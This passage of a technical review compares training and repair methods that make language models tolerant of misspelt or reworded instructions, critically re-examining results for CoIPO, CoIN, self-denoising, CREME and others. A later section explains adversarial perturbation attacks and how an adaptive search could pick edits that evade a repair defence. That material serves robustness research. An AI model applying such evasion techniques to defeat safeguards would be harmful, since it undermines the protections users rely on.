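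loss = 1 − cos(h(i), h(i′))

If each average had only two numbers, the averages (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25, so the loss would be 0.04. The averages (3, 4) and (6, 8) would have a loss of zero because they differ only in length, which doesn't affect cosine distance.

The averaging is necessary because a typo can change the number of tokens, and then the hidden states don't match up one to one. But averaging also hides small differences. In an instruction of 20 tokens, a change to one hidden state moves the average by only a twentieth as much, unless the typo also changes the hidden states of surrounding tokens. This may be why Agrawal and colleagues think alignment is less suited to subtle perturbations.

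For Llama 3, they used layer 16 of 32, a compromise between earlier layers, which capture basic meaning, and later ones, which represent more of the context. For Flan-T5, which has an encoder that processes the text and a decoder that generates the answer, they used the encoder's last layer. Nothing after the chosen layer affects the loss, so training changes only how the model processes the instruction. The later layers are unchanged, but they receive input closer to what a clean instruction would have produced.

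The clean text always passes through the original model, which gives training a fixed target. If the modules were on for both texts, they could reduce the loss to zero by giving every text the same hidden state, and the model could no longer tell tasks apart.

The drawback is that someone must know which instructions are perturbed to switch the modules on. Agrawal and colleagues knew because they made the perturbations themselves. A developer who knew that an instruction was damaged could correct it instead. Without that knowledge, the system would need a reliable error detector or would have to leave the modules on all the time.

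Leaving the alignment modules on for clean instructions might do little harm, judging by the published results. Average accuracy on clean instructions was 79.8% with alignment and 80.1% without it. If the modules had been off, the two figures should have been the same, because the models would have been identical. Agrawal and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the modules were on, they lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

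Alignment reduced the average PDR by about a third. It might work better with more suitable training data, since AdvMix consists mostly of samples rather than instructions. Each training pair also contains a single text, whereas in the actual task the modules process a damaged instruction and a clean sample together.

### Soft prompts and contrastive instruction tuning

Earlier work on alignment dealt with new wording rather than typos. Sun and colleagues found that unfamiliar phrasing lowered accuracy, and proposed training a soft prompt to reduce the effect. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that the model receives along with the vectors for ordinary tokens. The vectors don't correspond to any words, and the model's weights stay frozen during training. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of ten vectors has about 41,000 numbers to train.

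Sun and colleagues trained the vectors so that instructions with the same meaning would have similar effects on the model. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as aligning internal representations. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis comparing training methods, Sadrieh (2026) instead groups Sun and colleagues' method with those that make the model's output probabilities more consistent.

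*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called CoIN, which changes the model's weights. CoIN brings together the hidden states of equivalent instructions, each combined with its sample, and pushes those with different meanings apart. It does this alongside ordinary training on correct answers. A typical loss for this kind of contrastive learning is

loss = −log(e^(s₊/τ) ÷ (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ)))

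where s₊ is the cosine similarity between two equivalent inputs, each s₋ is the similarity to an input with a different meaning, and τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between them. Suppose τ is 0.05, s₊ is 0.9 and there is one different input, with a similarity of 0.8. The loss is about 0.13. If training lowers the 0.8 to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.002. The equivalent inputs therefore don't need identical hidden states, as long as they are clearly more similar to each other than to the rest.

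Yan and colleagues used only paraphrases as equivalent instructions, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They still report greater robustness to changes in characters, words, sentences and meaning. Any tolerance of misspellings must have carried over from training on correctly spelt text.

### How CoIPO compares prompts

At ICLR 2026, Yang and colleagues, who created NoisyPromptBench, presented a training method that compares answers instead of hidden states. They call it CoIPO, for Contrastive Learning-based Inverse Direct Preference Optimization. Direct preference optimisation uses two answers to one prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. CoIPO instead keeps the answer fixed and compares prompts.

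Each training example has three prompts: a clean prompt, a noisy copy of it, and a clean prompt for an unrelated task. The software attaches the first prompt's correct answer to all three, runs them through the model, and keeps only the model's probabilities at the positions of the answer's tokens.

To compare two sets of probabilities, p and q, CoIPO uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) ÷ q(v))

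The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. The result is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. For each token of the answer, the loss is

KL(noisy ‖ clean) − KL(noisy ‖ unrelated)

and Yang and colleagues add up these values over the whole answer. The loss falls when the noisy prompt's probabilities move towards the clean prompt's or away from the unrelated prompt's.

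In an invented example with only two possible answers, "positive" and "negative", the model gives "positive" a probability of 90% with the clean prompt and 50% with the unrelated one.

| Stage | "Positive" with the noisy prompt | KL from clean | KL from unrelated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| After training | 85% | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.26 |

Pushing the unrelated prompt away encourages the model's answers to depend on the task. If training only pulled the clean and noisy prompts together, the model could reach a loss of zero by giving the same answer to everything. But the push can be counterproductive, because many tasks share the answers "yes" and "no", so an unrelated prompt may rightly lead to the same answer.

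The published formula rewards agreement rather than correctness, so if the model answers the clean prompt wrongly, training encourages the same mistake on the noisy prompt. Unlike Agrawal and colleagues' method, the formula doesn't fix the target, so training could also reduce the loss by making the clean answer more like the noisy one. The loss also has no lower limit, because KL divergence can grow indefinitely as the unrelated prompt's probabilities move away.

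Yang and colleagues list a "contrastive loss ratio" of 1,000 in their settings, which suggests that they combined the formula with an ordinary loss for predicting the correct answer. That would address the first gap and help to explain why accuracy on clean prompts rose so much. However, they don't include this ordinary loss in what they call the overall loss.

They also justify CoIPO with information theory. If Y is the answer and H is the uncertainty that remains about it, they want to increase

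H(Y | unrelated, noisy) − H(Y | clean, noisy)

This difference is large when the clean prompt adds much more information about the answer than the unrelated prompt does. The true uncertainties are unknown, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from the model's predictions for the noisy prompt. With that substitution, the difference equals the CoIPO loss with its sign reversed. The algebra is correct, but the difference now measures information about the model's prediction rather than the correct answer. That prediction may be wrong because of the noise, so the derivation doesn't prove that training improves accuracy.

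### Results on NoisyPromptBench

Yang and colleagues drew their training data from 25 tasks in FLAN, a large collection of language tasks with instructions. They damaged each prompt with one of the four kinds of noise in NoisyPromptBench, then trained LoRA modules for one pass through the data. As baselines, they trained some copies of the models with CoIN and others by plain fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer noisy prompts correctly without comparing prompts.

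Each cell in the next table shows average accuracy, in per cent, with clean and then perturbed instructions, and the points lost in brackets.

| Model | No training | Plain fine-tuning | CoIN | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (LLaMA-7B) | 55.1 → 44.5 (10.58) | 57.3 → 54.1 (3.20) | 61.9 → 57.8 (4.08) | 67.0 → 63.1 (3.88) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3 → 71.5 (3.76) | 77.9 → 76.6 (1.36) | 82.9 → 81.1 (1.81) | 83.9 → 83.3 (0.54) |
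| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0 → 76.8 (3.19) | 80.2 → 79.7 (0.45) | 74.9 → 71.1 (3.75) | 85.0 → 83.7 (1.31) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.2 → 79.5 (4.73) | 84.2 → 84.0 (0.23) | 82.8 → 81.5 (1.33) | 85.4 → 84.9 (0.56) |

CoIPO gave every model its highest accuracy, with both clean and perturbed instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the average loss from 3.76 points to 0.54. But for the other three models, plain fine-tuning led to a smaller loss than CoIPO.

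A small drop in accuracy under noise doesn't always mean a model is good. Plain fine-tuning lowered Alpaca's accuracy on MRPC, the paraphrase task, from 62.0% to 41.0% with clean instructions, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy then stayed between 39% and 41% under noise, because Alpaca was already doing so poorly on the task. CoIPO was therefore clearly the better method for Alpaca, despite its slightly larger average drop.

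The case for CoIPO is weaker with the 72B model. Plain fine-tuning left clean accuracy unchanged at 84.2% but raised accuracy with misspelt instructions from 71.9% to 84.2%. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that training can produce tolerance to noise, even without a special loss. It also fits the possibility that the model lost accuracy before fine-tuning by copying misspelt labels, because fine-tuning would have taught it to write them correctly.

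Models trained with CoIPO still lose accuracy on some noisy instructions. On QQP, the question-comparison task, misspelling the instruction reduced CoIPO-trained Alpaca's accuracy from 66.0% to 48.5%, a loss of 17.5 points, compared with 12.4 for Alpaca without CoIPO training. For Qwen2.5-7B, replaced words caused the largest remaining loss, 1.6 points, perhaps because some replacements remove information.

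The baseline results for CoIN are harder to interpret. CoIN raised the 7B model's accuracy with clean instructions by nearly eight points but lowered the 14B model's by five. Yang and colleagues also describe the method backwards, writing that it makes prompts with the same meaning less similar. This is probably a writing error, because training that way would be unlikely to improve the 7B model so much.

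A simpler version of CoIPO compares prompts directly by the probability the model gives the answer under each one. On Qwen2.5-7B, this version lost 0.56 points under noise and full CoIPO lost 0.54. Accuracy averaged over the clean and noisy conditions was 82.9% for the simpler version and 83.5% for full CoIPO. On Alpaca, the simpler version lost 3.97 points under noise and full CoIPO lost 3.88. Full CoIPO's comparison of whole sets of probabilities therefore added a little accuracy but almost no noise tolerance.

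### Task training and noise tolerance

Much of CoIPO's advantage comes from a general improvement in accuracy, which also appears with clean instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose by 11.9 points with perturbed instructions and by 8.6 with clean ones. The remaining 3.2 points (allowing for rounding) came from a smaller drop in accuracy when instructions were perturbed. For Alpaca, accuracy rose by 18.6 points with perturbed instructions and by 11.9 with clean ones.

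This is probably partly because at least one test task was in the training data. Yang and colleagues don't list their 25 training tasks, but their example training pair comes from QQP, which is also in NoisyPromptBench. FLAN also contains the other four test tasks. CoIPO raised Alpaca's clean accuracy on QQP from 29.9% to 66.0%, which has more to do with learning the task than tolerating typos. Training on a task is legitimate, but the results then show little about how the model would handle a damaged instruction for an unfamiliar task.

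Training on the same kinds of noise that the benchmark uses probably also helped. In the example pair, though, "and 1+1=2" is inserted into one of the questions to be compared ("How can I make my and 1+1=2 hair grow?") rather than into the instruction. CoIPO was therefore trained partly on noisy samples, although the benchmark tests noisy instructions.

The experiment lacks a useful control, a model fine-tuned on the same tasks with clean prompts, since even plain fine-tuning used noisy prompts. That model's accuracy would show how much of the improvement comes from ordinary task training.

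The smaller differences are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues evaluated 300 samples and list a single random seed, which suggests they trained each model only once. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.8 points higher on QNLI with misspelt instructions than with clean ones. Chance variation of that size on one dataset makes it hard to rank methods whose average losses differ by less than a point.

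Training on these tasks did not broadly weaken the models' other abilities. The larger Qwen models improved on mathematics and programming, although the 7B model's programming score fell from 35.6% to 32.8%. These tests used clean prompts and compared CoIPO only with the untrained models, so the improvements may have come from the additional training rather than the CoIPO loss.

### Comparison with repair methods

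Yang and colleagues present CoIPO as an alternative to correcting prompts, but their main experiment includes no method that corrects prompts. An appendix adds two such methods, PromptAgent and BATPrompt, but not self-denoising or Robustness of Prompting.

PromptAgent, which searches for a better prompt using feedback from a model, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MRPC with clean instructions from 61.2% to 37.9%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it focuses on tuning worked examples and leaves errors in the prompt uncorrected. That makes it a poor representative of repair methods. The comparison table also mislabels CoIPO's averages over all five datasets as MRPC scores. CoIPO's average on MRPC was 77.6%, not 83.5%.

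BATPrompt is a better test of preprocessing. It compares clean and noisy prompts, describes the differences and uses them to write an improved prompt. It averaged 73.4% across the four kinds of noise, compared with 83.3% for CoIPO. Yang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that training works better than preprocessing.

However, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 75.3% with clean instructions before any training, so restoring the clean instruction perfectly would raise accuracy only to about that level, far below CoIPO's result. If BATPrompt used the same model, as seems likely, it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 73.4%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to noise. The part of CoIPO's lead above 75.3% comes mostly from training on the tasks.

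A fairer experiment would compare a model trained using CoIPO with one trained on clean prompts and given repaired versions of noisy instructions. Developers could also combine the two approaches by giving repaired instructions to a noise-tolerant model.

CoIPO has an advantage in speed because it adds no work when the model answers, whereas BATPrompt took an extra 16 seconds per sample. The delay matters less when a developer repairs an instruction once and reuses it.

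### Adding noise to instruction tuning

Alajrami and colleagues included the control missing from the CoIPO experiment. They tuned some copies of four models on clean instructions and other copies on perturbed ones. The models were the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, none of which had been instruction-tuned before.

The training data contained about 123,000 examples from three collections. Five versions of this data had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their instructions perturbed, with each of the six random generators described earlier producing an equal share of the perturbations. The samples and correct responses stayed the same, so the model learned to respond normally to a damaged instruction without comparing it with the clean one.

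Alajrami and colleagues also made five versions of each test. In the most heavily perturbed version, every instruction contained one kind of damage. The table shows accuracy on this version for MMLU, with five worked examples, and for BIG-bench Hard (BBH), where the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Benchmark | Untuned | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on perturbed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
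| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 68.6% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 60.8% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 80.3% | 80.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | 68.5% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH | 54.9% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH | 55.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BBH | 68.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BBH | 68.1% | 70.1% | 70.8% |

The benefit of noise is the difference between the last two columns. Comparing the noise-tuned model with the untuned one would also count the benefit of instruction tuning itself. For Llama 70B on MMLU, tuning on clean instructions accounts for 2.9 points of the total 4.3-point improvement.

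Most of the gains from noise were a few tenths of a point. Llama 70B had the largest gain on MMLU, from 71.4% to 72.8%. It also gained 1.2 points on MMLU when tested without worked examples, so the improvement is probably real, though small.

Qwen 7B scored 3.2 points higher on BBH after tuning on perturbed instructions than after tuning on clean ones, but only because clean tuning had lowered its score so much. The best version, with noise in half of the training instructions, reached 54.8%, just below the untuned model's 54.9%. Noise prevented most of the harm from tuning but did not make the model more robust than it was before tuning. Answering BBH questions without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen 7B scored 43.2% after tuning on clean instructions and 42.1% after tuning on perturbed ones.

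Even the most successful model, Llama 70B, stayed sensitive to noise after tuning on perturbed instructions. When tuned on clean instructions, it scored 78.1% on clean MMLU and lost 6.7 points on the fully perturbed version. When tuned on perturbed instructions, it scored 78.6% and lost 5.8 points, so its PDR fell only from about 0.086 to 0.074. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, since no model can recover every deleted or replaced word.

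The reported standard deviations are small but probably understate the uncertainty. Many are 0.0 on the clean tests, which suggests that the three runs repeated the evaluation rather than the training. Llama 8B's results on clean BBH show how much training can vary. As the share of perturbed instructions in training increased from 0% to 100%, its scores were 63.0%, 66.0%, 62.7%, 62.9% and 66.2%. The amount of noise doesn't easily explain this irregular pattern, and the scores differ by up to 3.5 percentage points, which is more than most of the gains in the table.

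### The GSM8K scores

Alajrami and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The results for untuned Qwen 7B with step-by-step reasoning show why the GSM8K results are difficult to use.

| Share of test instructions perturbed | Reported accuracy | Accuracy ÷ share perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.9% | |
| 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 22.9% | 46% |
| 75% | 33.0% | 44% |
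| 100% | 42.7% | 43% |

When a quarter of the instructions are perturbed, the reported accuracy is 12.5%. But the other three quarters are still clean, and if the model still solved 79.9% of those, it would score about 60% overall even if it got every perturbed problem wrong. Accuracy then rises as more of the test is perturbed, which makes no sense if the scores measure harm from noise. The same pattern appears for all four models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Alajrami and colleagues don't explain it.

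A scoring error could produce figures like these. If the program counted correct answers only among the perturbed problems but divided by the total number of problems, the score would rise with the share of problems perturbed. Dividing each score by that share gives fairly similar values, between 43% and 50%. This is consistent with a scoring error but doesn't confirm it.

If the explanation is right, the scores for the fully perturbed test are still valid, because that test consists entirely of perturbed problems. Noisy training would then have raised scores on that test by about a point for the two larger models and half a point for Qwen 7B, and lowered Llama 8B's by 0.3 points. But until the cause is known, the GSM8K scores are weak evidence for or against noisy training, and they don't show that perturbing more of the test makes it easier.

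### The risk of ignoring the instruction

Training can make a model tolerant of damaged instructions by improving how well it interprets them or by making it rely on them less. Either way, the model gives the right answer on a familiar task with an obvious sample. The difference matters when the task is unusual, such as labelling a review by the reviewer's age instead of their opinion.

A model may need the instruction very little during training. In one of their smaller experiments, Alajrami and colleagues tuned Llama 8B on instructions with all the words in random order, then tested it on clean benchmarks. It scored 62.3% on BBH and 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 60.9% and 56.0% after training on the original instructions. The reported standard deviations are between one and about two points, so the two versions performed roughly equally.

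Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the model can infer much of the task from the input itself. They also propose that noise acts as regularisation, discouraging the model from relying too closely on particular phrasing. Both explanations are plausible, but the study's tests don't include instructions that conflict with the task the input suggests, so they can't show whether noisy training makes a model worse at following an unexpected request.

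CoIPO's comparison with an unrelated prompt could help here, because it trains the model to respond differently to different tasks. Yang and colleagues don't test this benefit directly. All five tasks in NoisyPromptBench are common, and the answer labels in the instructions already indicate what to do.

### Conflicting updates from different wordings

Sadrieh compared training methods on paraphrased instructions using four models from two families. The methods included fine-tuning on several wordings, CoIN, and PPCL, which makes output probabilities more similar across wordings. They generally improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce per-example variance, which measures how much the result for one example changes with the wording.

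Similarly, most of CoIPO's improvement also appeared with clean instructions, but the thesis did not test CoIPO or typos. Sadrieh also found that the gains from CoIN and PPCL did not transfer to test data that differed from the training data. According to the thesis, CoIN mostly aligned the representations of answer labels, not those of prompts.

Averaging a model's performance for each wording can hide this kind of instability. On average, the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results for individual examples. One wording may therefore work better than another on one film review and worse on a different one, even if both have the same overall accuracy.

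Sadrieh traces part of the problem to how training combines the wordings. For each wording, training calculates a gradient, which specifies how to change every weight. For 57% of the trainable weights, the gradients for at least two wordings specified changes in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients therefore cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

Prompt-TIES, one of two methods Sadrieh developed, reduces this cancellation. It discards the smallest changes, determines whether the different wordings mostly increase or decrease each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose four wordings produce changes of +0.3, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.4 to one weight, all large enough to keep. Ordinary averaging gives +0.05, whereas Prompt-TIES excludes the negative change and gives +0.2. The other method, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random instead of by size and enlarges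 the rest to compensate.

The two methods nearly halved per-example variance with little loss of accuracy, but only when training updated all the model's weights. If clean and misspelt versions of an instruction also produce conflicting gradients, the same approach could improve training on noisy instructions. Sadrieh's experiments don't test that, and training every weight takes far more memory than training the LoRA modules used in the other experiments.

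## Comparing the defences on the same perturbed instructions

Agrawal and colleagues found that fine-tuned self-denoising undid more of the damage caused by perturbed instructions than any other defence they compared. Iterative self-denoising did best among the methods that need no training, but its lead over instruction ensembling was mostly on misspelled instructions.

The table shows the average PDR with each defence and the share of the undefended PDR that the defence removed. The last column is an estimate of accuracy with perturbed instructions, calculated from the clean accuracy and the average PDR.

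| Defence | Average PDR | Reduction in PDR | Clean accuracy | Estimated perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | | 80.1% | 70.1% |
| Fine-tuned iterative self-denoising | 0.051 | 59.2% | 79.1% | 75.1% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 0.070 | 44.3% | 80.0% | 74.4% |
| Single-pass self-denoising | 0.073 | 41.7% | 80.0% | 74.2% |
| Representation alignment | 0.083 | 33.8% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
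| Instruction ensembling | 0.084 | 33.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.146 | −16.3% | 79.3% | 67.7% |

The defences look closer together in accuracy than in PDR. The five that help are within two points of one another in estimated accuracy. Fine-tuning raises the reduction in PDR from 44.3% to 59.2% but adds only about 0.7 points to estimated accuracy, partly because it also lowers clean accuracy.

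### Misspellings and replaced words

The averages combine very different results for the two attacks. The next table gives the PDR for each attack and, in brackets, the share of the undefended PDR that the defence removed.

| Defence | DeepWordBug (misspellings) | TextFooler (replaced words) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.077 | 0.174 |
| Fine-tuned iterative self-denoising | 0.030 (61%) | 0.072 (59%) |
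| Iterative self-denoising | 0.015 (81%) | 0.125 (28%) |
| Single-pass self-denoising | 0.016 (79%) | 0.130 (25%) |
| Representation alignment | 0.053 (31%) | 0.113 (35%) |
| Instruction ensembling | 0.037 (52%) | 0.130 (25%) |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.110 (−43%) | 0.182 (−5%) |

Single-pass self-denoising beat both ensembling and alignment on misspellings. With replaced words, it tied with ensembling and did worse than alignment.

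Fine-tuning helps with replaced words but hurts with misspellings, so the better version depends on which errors occur. By these figures, the untrained iterative version is better if replaced words like TextFooler's account for fewer than about 22% of damaged instructions and misspellings account for the rest. The overall averages favour fine-tuning more strongly because TextFooler causes more than twice as much damage as DeepWordBug and so has more influence on them.

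Agrawal and colleagues suggest that alignment and ensembling work when an edit changes the meaning substantially, but may not suit subtler edits. This is partly right for alignment, which beats untrained self-denoising on replaced words. But ensembling removes half of the loss from misspellings and only a quarter of the loss from replaced words, which doesn't fit their suggestion.

Alignment is most fairly compared with fine-tuned repair, because both were trained on the same AdvMix pairs. Fine-tuned repair had the lower PDR on both attacks. Alignment's lead over untrained self-denoising on replaced words may therefore come from training on TextFooler's substitutions rather than from aligning hidden states.

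Results also vary by model and dataset:

| Defence | Llama 3 | Flan-T5 | CoLA | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| Fine-tuned iterative self-denoising | 0.082 | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.036 |
| Iterative self-denoising | 0.119 | 0.021 | 0.053 | 0.091 | 0.065 |
| Single-pass self-denoising | 0.122 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.077 |
| Representation alignment | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.080 |
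| Instruction ensembling | 0.142 | 0.026 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.214 | 0.078 | 0.115 | 0.150 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning helped Llama 3 a lot, but on Flan-T5 it only matched the untrained iterative version. On CoLA, alignment and all three forms of self-denoising were within 0.005 of one another. Repeating the repair helped on SST-2 and slightly hurt on QNLI, and overall it raised accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

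### Limits of the experiment

In a paper for a 2025 workshop on trust in language models, Agrawal and colleagues tested two small models, the newer from 2024, on three tasks with two possible answers each. The results therefore provide little evidence about how current large models would repair instructions, or how repair affects tasks with longer answers.

The main results have no confidence intervals, and each PDR for an attack averages only 36 combinations of instruction and model. A change of 0.1 in one combination's PDR would move the average by about 0.003, the whole difference between single-pass and iterative self-denoising. The gap between 0.016 and 0.037 on misspellings is more convincing, but a few unusual instructions could still account for much of it. Ensembling also depends on random sampling, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

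Several defences also relied on information that a deployed system might lack. Self-denoising and ensembling used a list of protected words, presumably the undamaged labels, and alignment depended on knowing which instructions were damaged.

The methods also received different amounts of tuning. Agrawal and colleagues chose the worked examples for the repair prompt by comparing validation results. For fine-tuned repair and alignment, they used the same LoRA settings, taken from earlier research, although the two methods train the model to do different things. They also don't report trying other layers for alignment, so alignment might have done better with more tuning.

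AdvMix contains the same kinds of error as the test, so the experiment can't show how much of the 59.2% reduction would remain on unfamiliar errors. Leaving TextFooler and DeepWordBug out of the training data but keeping them in the test would measure this.

Finally, the paper doesn't show how each defence copes as damage increases. Yang and colleagues propose a measure that could help, the decoding radius. It is the largest number of character edits at which accuracy stays at or above a chosen level:

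R(a) = the largest r for which accuracy after r edits is at least a

For example, if accuracy is 82% after four edits, 80% after six and 76% after eight, and nobody tested five or seven, the decoding radius for 80% is six. CoIPO training increased a model's decoding radius on MNLI. Part of that increase comes from higher clean accuracy, because accuracy can then drop further before it reaches the chosen level. No one has yet published a comparison of decoding radii for self-denoising, ensembling and alignment together.

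### Attacks that take account of the defence

An adaptive attack searches for edits that harm the model and its defence together. Agrawal and colleagues describe a search for edits that lower performance, but they don't say they ran it against a defended model. In their formula for PDR, the perturbed instruction is P(i), which depends on the instruction i and not on the defence. They therefore most likely tested the defences on edits chosen to harm an undefended model.

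Making the search adaptive would require changing only its goal function, one of the components described in *TextAttack* (2020). The program would repair each candidate instruction, then measure accuracy with the repaired version.

The figures in this example are invented. The clean instruction gives 90% accuracy, and the search may make one edit.

| Edit | Accuracy with no defence | Accuracy after self-denoising |
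|---|---|---|
| "sentiment" to "sentimnt" | 78% | 90% |
| "classify" to "clasify" | 85% | 90% |
| "sentiment" to "feeling" | 84% | 84% |

An ordinary search would choose "sentimnt", and self-denoising would then appear to solve the problem, with a PDR of zero. An adaptive search would choose "feeling", which the repair leaves in place because it is correct English. The PDR would then be 1 − 84/90, or about 0.07. *TextAttack* gives the example of a film review in which changing "perfect" to "spotless" reversed a classifier's answer. A repair prompt that looks for errors would probably leave "spotless" unchanged.

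An attacker restricted to misspellings could still search for one that the model corrects to the wrong word. For example, the model might correct "tet", a misspelling of "text", to "test". The PDR of 0.015 for misspellings is therefore an optimistic estimate of how self-denoising would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

An adaptive attack on self-denoising would add few model calls to the search. Each candidate needs one to five repair calls, while scoring it on a whole dataset takes thousands of labelling calls. Greedy decoding also makes the repair predictable. Attacking an ensemble would take five times as many labelling calls, and the random repairs would make small differences between candidates harder to measure. Ensembling could then look more robust only because the search failed, so a fair test would allow a larger query limit.

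Adaptive attacks matter little when errors are accidental, because a person who mistypes "classify" isn't choosing the typo that the defence handles worst. Against deliberate attacks, randomised smoothing has an advantage because a valid certificate covers every replacement of the stated number of words, including those an adaptive search would find.

### CREME: editing one layer

Code generation is a harder test of repair, because a prompt may contain function names and examples that have to stay exactly as written. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, compared iterative self-denoising and LoRA alignment with their own method, CREME. (This is a different group from the one that studied second-language English.)

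CREME changes a single matrix in one layer of the model. It needs a clean prompt, a damaged copy of it and tests that check whether a generated program works. The method has three steps:

1. The model writes programs from both prompts, and the software records how often they pass the tests.
2. The model processes the damaged prompt again, but the software replaces its hidden states at one layer with those from the clean prompt. It repeats this for every layer and selects the one where the replacement restores the most accuracy.
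3. Training adjusts the matrix that produces the output of that layer's feedforward part, so that the damaged prompt leads to hidden states closer to the clean ones.

The score for each layer in step 2 is

restoration = (accuracy after replacement − damaged accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy)

If clean accuracy is 70%, damaged accuracy is 20% and a replacement raises it to 50%, the restoration is 0.6. If several layers tie, CREME selects the one whose hidden states differ most between the two prompts.

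Training in step 3 uses the loss

distance(damaged, clean) + 0.1 × distance(clean after editing, clean before editing)

where each distance is the mean squared difference between two sets of hidden states. The second term discourages changes to the way the model processes clean prompts. Training lasts for at most 20 updates and uses one pair of prompts for each kind of error.

Choosing the layer carefully gives a moderate benefit. In a separate test, CREME recovered about 37% of the lost accuracy with the selected layer and 30% with a randomly chosen middle layer.

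### Results on code

Liu and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7b and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of Python problems with shorter descriptions. The main comparison covers instructions with deleted prepositions and instructions that combine a missing letter with a keyboard typo, as in "pythn" and "chevk". The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all their tests on the first attempt.

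| Model and benchmark | Damage | Clean | No defence | Self-denoising | LoRA alignment | CREME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | Typos | 60.0 | 22.0 | 6.2 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | Prepositions | 58.3 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| CodeLlama, MBPP | Typos | 68.8 | 20.8 | 3.3 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| CodeLlama, MBPP | Prepositions | 71.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | Typos | 73.9 | 30.0 | 1.4 | 37.9 | 42.2 |
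| Qwen, HumanEval | Prepositions | 62.5 | 23.8 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen, MBPP | Typos | 78.0 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, MBPP | Prepositions | 76.9 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 47.7 | 54.8 |

CREME scored highest in seven of the eight settings, and self-denoising in the other. The average relative change was a 64% gain for CREME, a 52% gain for alignment and a 25% loss for self-denoising. (The paper's text gives 63% for CREME.) CREME raised average accuracy from 23.4% to 37.3%, less than a third of the way to the 68.7% average on clean instructions.

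The undefended scores are so low because Liu and colleagues kept only prompts whose pass rate had fallen by at least 30 points. This selection can exaggerate a defence's benefit. Some of these prompts probably did badly by chance and would improve on another attempt without any defence. The selection also leaves out prompts that the errors hadn't harmed, which a bad repair could damage.

Even so, self-denoising did badly. It reduced Qwen's success rate on misspelt HumanEval prompts from 30.0% to 1.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama may have been unable to follow the repair prompt because it had no instruction tuning. They also suggest that HumanEval's longer prompts, which average 232 characters compared with 88 for MBPP, give the model more text to change by mistake.

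Both explanations fit the results, since self-denoising helped only Qwen on MBPP. However, Liu and colleagues describe their Qwen model as instruction-tuned, while "Qwen2.5-Coder-7B" normally refers to the version without that training. A score of 1.4% also suggests that the repair damaged the format, perhaps by removing code or adding commentary. The experiment is good evidence that self-denoising can fail badly with an unsuitable model or prompt, but weaker evidence against using it with models that follow instructions well.

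The comparison between CREME and alignment is also uneven. In the evaluation, each method apparently learned from one prompt pair at a time, whereas Agrawal and colleagues trained alignment on 2,882 pairs. Alignment's average in that evaluation was still only 3.4 points lower than CREME's.

CREME changed average accuracy on clean prompts by no more than 0.7 points after 40 sampled edits for each combination of model and benchmark. In a wider test of 20 kinds of error, it recovered about 30% of the lost accuracy on average, but only 16% when a sentence had been rephrased. Each edit was tested on other prompts with the same kind of error, so these figures don't show whether editing a model for typos also improves its accuracy on prompts with missing words.

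### A second comparison on code

*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, published in September 2026, reports milder results for iterative self-denoising. The researchers tested three code models, with 1.3 to 32 billion parameters, on HumanEval, MBPP and a set of LeetCode problems. Each benchmark had versions with altered characters, altered words and rephrased paragraphs. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no defence.

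| Method | Characters | Words | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative self-denoising | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Repair by a much larger model | +0.8 | −1.3 | −12.6 |
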